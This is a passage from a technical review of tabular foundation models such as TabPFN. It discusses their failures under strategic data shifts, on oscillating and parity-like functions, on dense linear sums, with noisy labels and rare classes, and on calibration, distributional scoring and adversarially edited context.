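If applicants paid off debts instead, and lower debt really does make default less likely, their true risk would fall along with their predicted risk. A network trained to predict from associations can't distinguish paying off a debt from closing a card, because the two can look equally favourable in past data.

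CALD might detect that the applicants have changed, but it couldn't determine whether their risk had changed, and its stated scope excludes deliberate manipulation. The bank gets useful new labels only after the loans have had time to default, and by then applicants may have adapted to the next set of predictions. The bank also never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

Drift-Resilient TabPFN's prior doesn't represent this kind of feedback, because the changes it simulates depend on time, not on predictions. O'PRIOR comes closer, because the relationship between some columns and the label weakens or reverses in the query rows, but it doesn't simulate a cause for the change. A generator could do so by scoring the query rows with a first model, changing the columns that applicants control in whichever direction improves their scores, and recomputing everything that depends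 on those columns. Its developers would have to decide which columns people can change, how difficult or expensive the changes are, and how much people know about the model, none of which is recorded in a table of past loans.

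## Difficult functions, unusual columns and the reliability of stated probabilities

A tabular foundation model can also fail when the data haven't shifted. The clinic's new patients might come from the same hospital in the same month as the 300 diagnosed ones and still get poor predictions if the prior rarely produces the kind of rule behind the diagnosis, or if a column looks unlike those in the synthetic tables. A network that ranks patients well may still give probabilities that are too high or too low.

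### Fast oscillations

*TabPFN-3* reports that TabPFN-2.5 generally did well on waves but struggled with fast oscillations. An example would be a sensor reading that rises and falls 30 times across the range of one feature. A table of 900 rows would have 30 rows per cycle, enough for a person to draw the curve. Prior Labs improved the sine functions in its synthetic data generator, and TabPFN-3 performs well across the whole range of frequencies.

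A shortage of data is unlikely to have caused the failure. If the wave has height 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, each row adds an average of 0.55 nats of evidence for the wave over pure noise. After about 50 rows, this evidence would outweigh prior odds of a trillion to one against the wave, so exact Bayesian inference would find it if the prior included it at all. TabPFN-2.5's training tables must therefore have contained few or no waves this fast, or the model failed to learn from the ones they did contain. Since it could predict slower waves, the most natural explanation is a gap in the prior, which the developers found and filled. The evidence for this is indirect, because TabPFN-3 also has a new architecture and the developers published no version of it without the new sine functions.

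The first TabPFN had a much larger gap. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (McCarter, 2025) tested it on labels that alternated along a single feature and found no sign that it could detect a periodic pattern. Its probabilities moved closer to 50% as the number of cycles in the data increased.

### Products with many signs

Hoo, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Weights & Caches*, found that TabPFN-3.5, a current model, fails on tables where the label is the product of five or six features, without any noise. Each feature is positive or negative at random, with a size between about 0.6 and 1.6. For example, 1.2 × (−0.8) × 0.9 × 1.1 × (−1.3) is about 1.24, and changing the sign of any one factor changes the result to about −1.24.

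TabPFN-3.5 predicted values near zero for almost every row. Its median R², the share of the label's variation that a model explains, was between −0.02 and 0.02, so it did no better than always predicting the average label. This did not happen when all the features were positive. With mixed signs, it still got the size of the product right, but it split the probability between the positive and negative answers, which cancelled out when averaged.

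The sign of the product depends on whether the number of negative factors is even or odd, a property called parity. Parity is hard to learn because the features help to predict it only when all of them are used together. But these tables contained enough data to predict the sign. Five features have 32 possible sign patterns, so a context of 256 rows has about eight examples of each. With six features there are about four, and copying the sign from a row with the same pattern would still nearly always work.

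Hoo and colleagues gave the model's weights to GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to find and repair the fault without training by gradient descent. It found that the early layers encode the number of negative factors but the later layers lose it. GPT-6 Astra then edited the weights so that the count reaches the output and determines the sign. On 240 new tables, the median R² rose above 0.99 in every setting. The average error on a small version of TabArena rose by 0.08%.

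The network therefore already computed what it needed but had not learned to use it, perhaps because such products are rare in its prior. They are probably also rare in TabArena, since fixing the fault didn't improve the score there. A high rank on that benchmark is no evidence that a model can handle interactions among five or more features.

Newer versions may not be better at this in every respect. McCarter found in 2025 that TabPFN v2 seemed to learn parity approximately. Version 2 compares individual cells, while TabPFN-3.5 compresses each row first, which might explain the difference in results. But the two tests used different tables, and nobody seems to have run both models on the same ones.

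### Few relevant columns or many

Linear relationships are simpler still, and their difficulty depends on how many columns matter. Zhang and colleagues generated tables with 100 features, of which 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30 affected the label, each with a coefficient of 1. They varied the noise and used 50 or 500 context rows. They compared TabPFN v2 with LASSO, SCAD and MCP. LASSO is a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and shrinks the rest, while SCAD and MCP shrink large coefficients less. They used 1,000 extra labelled rows to choose the settings for these three methods.

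TabPFN generally predicted better than LASSO when at most ten features mattered. It tended to beat SCAD and MCP when at least five mattered, especially with little data or much noise. To estimate coefficients, Zhang and colleagues fitted an ordinary linear model to TabPFN's predictions. For 500 rows and moderate noise, the table gives the typical bias in a coefficient whose true value is 1. This is the square root of the published squared bias.

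| Features that matter (of 100) | TabPFN v2 | LASSO | SCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

TabPFN's bias grows quickly as more features affect the target. When all 100 features had a coefficient of 1, it did much worse than ordinary least-squares linear regression, and adding rows didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the prior contains few such tables, which is plausible because most variables in version 2's causal graphs have very few links. They couldn't check because the generator is not public.

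Such sums occur in practice, as when a hospital bill adds up many items or a questionnaire score adds up many answers. An analyst who suspects such a relationship could add the total as a new column, or at least compare the network with a linear model. No one seems to have published a rerun of the dense test on TabPFN-3.5 or its current rivals, so they may or may not share the weakness.

### Awkward columns

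The sparse tables also test resistance to irrelevant columns. When only one feature mattered and the noise was moderate, the estimated coefficients of the other 99 were almost exactly zero. Even the first TabPFN gave a similar result on real data. McCarter tested it on 57 tissue samples with 22,283 gene measurements each, although its developers intended it for at most 100 features. It nearly matched logistic regression at recognising cancer and clearly outperformed XGBoost.

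The evidence on outliers and missing values is older and less direct. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2025 *Nature* paper presented TabPFN v2 as robust to both. Prior Labs has since changed the network's inputs, and the rank encoding in TabPFN-3.5 should make extreme values less harmful. But average benchmark scores don't measure how quickly accuracy falls as outliers become more common. Measuring that would require adding increasing numbers of outliers to the same tables, and no such test of a current model appears to be public.

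These models are also largely untested on values that are missing for a reason, such as the result of a medical test that the doctor saw no reason to order. TabPFN-3 receives a marker for each missing value, so it could learn from such gaps, but Prior Labs' list of changes to the model's prior doesn't mention them. O'PRIOR does generate them, though its developers tested only a small network.

Filling in missing values before passing the table to the model also hides which values were missing. Adding a yes-or-no column for "tested" preserves that information.

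Columns with many categories, a possible weakness on BeyondArena, have had more attention. Prior Labs adapted its prior and its encodings to these columns, and *TabPFN-3.5* calls the new model's results on BeyondArena's many-category datasets particularly strong.

In columns of names, addresses or free text, nearly every value may be unique. The ordinary TabPFN-3.5 can't process text, so for STRABLE, a benchmark of 108 tables with text columns, Prior Labs converted the text into numbers based on how often each term occurs. TabPFN-3.5 did significantly better than all the methods in the benchmark's original paper. The comparison didn't include models released after that paper.

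### Wrong labels and rare classes

Some of the clinic's 300 diagnoses may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of wrong labels using simulated tables with five features and two classes. In one design, the classes formed two overlapping clouds of points, and 90% of the rows belonged to one class. In the other, the boundary between the classes was curved. They randomly flipped between 10% and 40% of the context labels and tested how well TabPFN v2 predicted the original, correct labels.

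With clean labels and more than 2,000 rows, TabPFN did as well as the best possible classifier. With 30% of the labels wrong, it came close to that level with about 5,000 rows or more. Linear discriminant analysis, which is designed for clouds of this kind, was not robust to label errors, and a nearest-neighbour method was generally less robust than TabPFN. With 40% of the labels wrong, TabPFN needed much more data.

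Wrong labels can distort the probabilities without changing the predicted class. If a share ρ of the labels in each class is wrong, a true probability p becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p. With ρ = 0.3, a patient with a 90% risk appears to have a 66% risk, which is still above 50%, so the predicted class stays correct. A clinic could tolerate many such errors if it only needs a yes or no, but not if it reads the probability as a risk.

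Diagnostic errors are also rarely symmetric. If doctors miss 40% of heart disease cases and never diagnose a healthy patient by mistake, a true risk of 70% appears as 42%, which also changes the predicted class from disease to no disease. Nothing in the table would reveal this, and more rows with the same errors would only bring the network's prediction closer to 42%.

Rare classes can make stated probabilities unreliable even if every label is right. Suppose a bank has 1,000 labelled transactions, one of them fraudulent, and no useful features. Under a prior in which every fraud rate is equally likely, the probability that the next transaction is fraudulent is 2/1,002, about twice the observed share. The prior still has a large influence after 1,000 rows because only one of them is a fraud.

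The probability of fraud may also never exceed 50%, in which case a program that outputs the more likely class flags no transactions. TabPFN-3's software can choose a different threshold, for instance to maximise the F1 score. This changes which transactions the bank flags but not how accurate the probabilities are. Here too, no published study seems to have made one class progressively rarer and measured the effect on a current model.

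### What a stated probability should mean

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. Suppose the clinic has ten new patients. Four of the first five turn out to have heart disease, and so does one of the other five. Three models might have made these predictions:

| Prediction for the first five and the other five | Calibrated? | Area under the ROC curve | Average log loss |
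|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | No, overconfident | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 for everyone | Yes | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The model that predicts 0.5 for everyone is calibrated but useless, so calibration alone is not enough. The overconfident model ranks the patients exactly as well as the best one, so both have the same area under the ROC curve, which depends only on the ranking. TabArena uses this score for all its two-class datasets, so a high rating there is little evidence that a stated probability of 95% is reliable.

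Ten patients are far too few to check this reliably. Even if the true risk in the first group is exactly 80%, about a quarter of such groups of five will have three or fewer ill patients, making the model look overconfident by chance.

An exact Bayesian predictor is calibrated on average over its prior. Its prediction is the share of positive labels among all simulated cases with the same context and query row, so exactly 70% of all simulated cases with a prediction of 70% are positive. But the clinic has only one table, and predictions for a single table can be systematically too high or too low. For example, if the prior treats every rate of positives as equally likely and the true rate in one table is 90%, predictions from four context rows average 77%, which is too low. In a table with a true rate of 10%, they average 23%, which is too high, and the two errors cancel only when averaged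 across tables.

More rows reduce the error if the prior contains the true process. With 100 rows, the prediction for the 90% table averages 89%. If the true process lies outside the prior, the error can remain no matter how many rows there are. The network also adds its own approximation error, such as the underconfidence that Hülskamp and colleagues found near class boundaries.

Users can correct some of these errors with labelled rows that are not in the context. TabPFN-3 offers temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number. In the example with ten patients, a temperature of 2.1 would turn 0.95 and 0.05 into 0.8 and 0.2. But a single number can't correct a model that is overconfident for older patients and underconfident for younger ones.

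### Scoring the whole distribution

When predicting a quantity, such as days in hospital, the models give a whole distribution, but the usual benchmarks hardly test it. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) points out that TabArena and TALENT generally score regression by the error of a single predicted number. *ScoringBench* (2026), by the same researchers, introduced a benchmark that tests the predicted distribution.

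ScoringBench uses proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true distribution. One of them is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the true value, X and X′ are independent draws from the predicted distribution, and E stands for the average. For the signed products, suppose the answer is 1 and the model gives 1 and −1 a probability of one half each. The average distance from a draw to the answer is 1, and so is the average distance between two draws, so the CRPS is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A forecast of exactly 0 has a CRPS of 1. Both forecasts average 0, so the squared error of the average prediction is the same, although the two-peaked forecast contains much more information.

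The benchmark has 101 regression datasets, each limited to 2,400 context rows and 600 test rows per split. In the results of 8 September 2026, EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3 were nearly tied for first by CRPS, with average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73 among about 50 entries, many of them variants of one model. The leading group was significantly better than versions of XGBoost adapted to predict distributions. TabPFN-3.5 came out six days after these results. The paper *TabPFN-3.5* reports that the model now ranks first and wins 78% of the splits against EXAONE.

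Other scoring rules give different rankings, and a model that does well on single predictions can do less well on distributions. The right rule depends on the use. For example, a hospital mainly concerned about running out of beds might choose a rule that gives more weight to errors about long stays. Landsgesell and colleagues also tried a conformal method, which adjusts predicted ranges using the errors on held-out rows. It did not improve TabICLv2's scores, probably because the model's training already rewards accurate distributions.

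These results don't establish how the models behave on large or messy tables. Landsgesell and colleagues used a limit of 2,400 rows, which they acknowledge may favour foundation models, and filled in all missing values before giving the data to any model.

A good CRPS also doesn't prove calibration, because the score rewards narrow distributions as well as calibrated ones. A direct check is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the predicted 95% ranges. Zhang and colleagues measured this for TabPFN v2 on five real datasets with 1,000 context rows each. Coverage averaged 95.2% and was between 93.9% and 96.8% on each dataset. A Gaussian process reached 93.8%, with wider ranges on average.

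This result from researchers outside Prior Labs is encouraging, but five ordinary datasets are a small sample, and the model is now several versions old. The ranges could also average 95% coverage while being too narrow for patients whose outcomes are hard to predict and too wide for the others. Coverage can fall far below 95% outside the region covered by the data. With 11 points from a simulated quadratic curve, the 95% ranges contained only 43% of the values beyond that region.

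ScoringBench covers only regression, and there is no equivalent benchmark for class probabilities. TabArena uses log loss for datasets with three or more classes, which penalises overconfidence but mixes calibration with accuracy. An independent calibration study of the newest classifiers would be valuable, but none seems to have appeared yet.

### Deliberately difficult inputs

Another kind of test changes a few values to see how far a prediction can move. A tabular foundation model's input includes the labelled rows, so anyone who can add or edit those rows can influence other people's predictions without access to the weights.

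Even harmless-looking changes to the labelled data can affect predictions in odd ways. McCarter gave the first TabPFN two labelled points, one red at −1 and one green at +1. Adding copies of the red point raised the predicted probability of red on the negative side, as expected, but also raised the probability of green on the positive side. This was probably a quirk of the network, and it doesn't show how a current model would respond to a deliberate attack.

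*Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026), which looks for signs of unreliable predictions in the model's internal vectors, cites two studies that examine TabPFN's robustness more systematically. The paper dates from July, so neither study can have included TabPFN-3.5, Mitra-v2 or Kumo Tabular, which all came out in September. How easily small changes cause errors in these models is an open question.

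Someone could also tamper with the stored digest of the context rows. Hoo and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write a program that edits this digest. On ten new tables with a straight-line trend, the program made TabPFN-3.5 predict roughly the opposite trend, with varying success. They present this as a way to steer the model. It also means a clinic should protect a stored digest as carefully as the records, because inspecting the records or the weights would not reveal the change.

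Developers could also use difficult tables to improve a model. A program would search the generator's settings for tables that the network predicts badly, add them to the training data and repeat. It would need to keep only tables that a second method predicts well, since otherwise it would soon end up with tables with random labels, which no method can predict. The signed products would qualify, because a simple lookup solves them and TabPFN-3.5 does not.

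Training on such tables would probably make predictions for ordinary tables somewhat worse, as with O'PRIOR's planted shortcuts. Prior Labs doesn't list an automatic search of this kind among its changes for TabPFN-3, and nobody seems to have published a test of one on the latest models.
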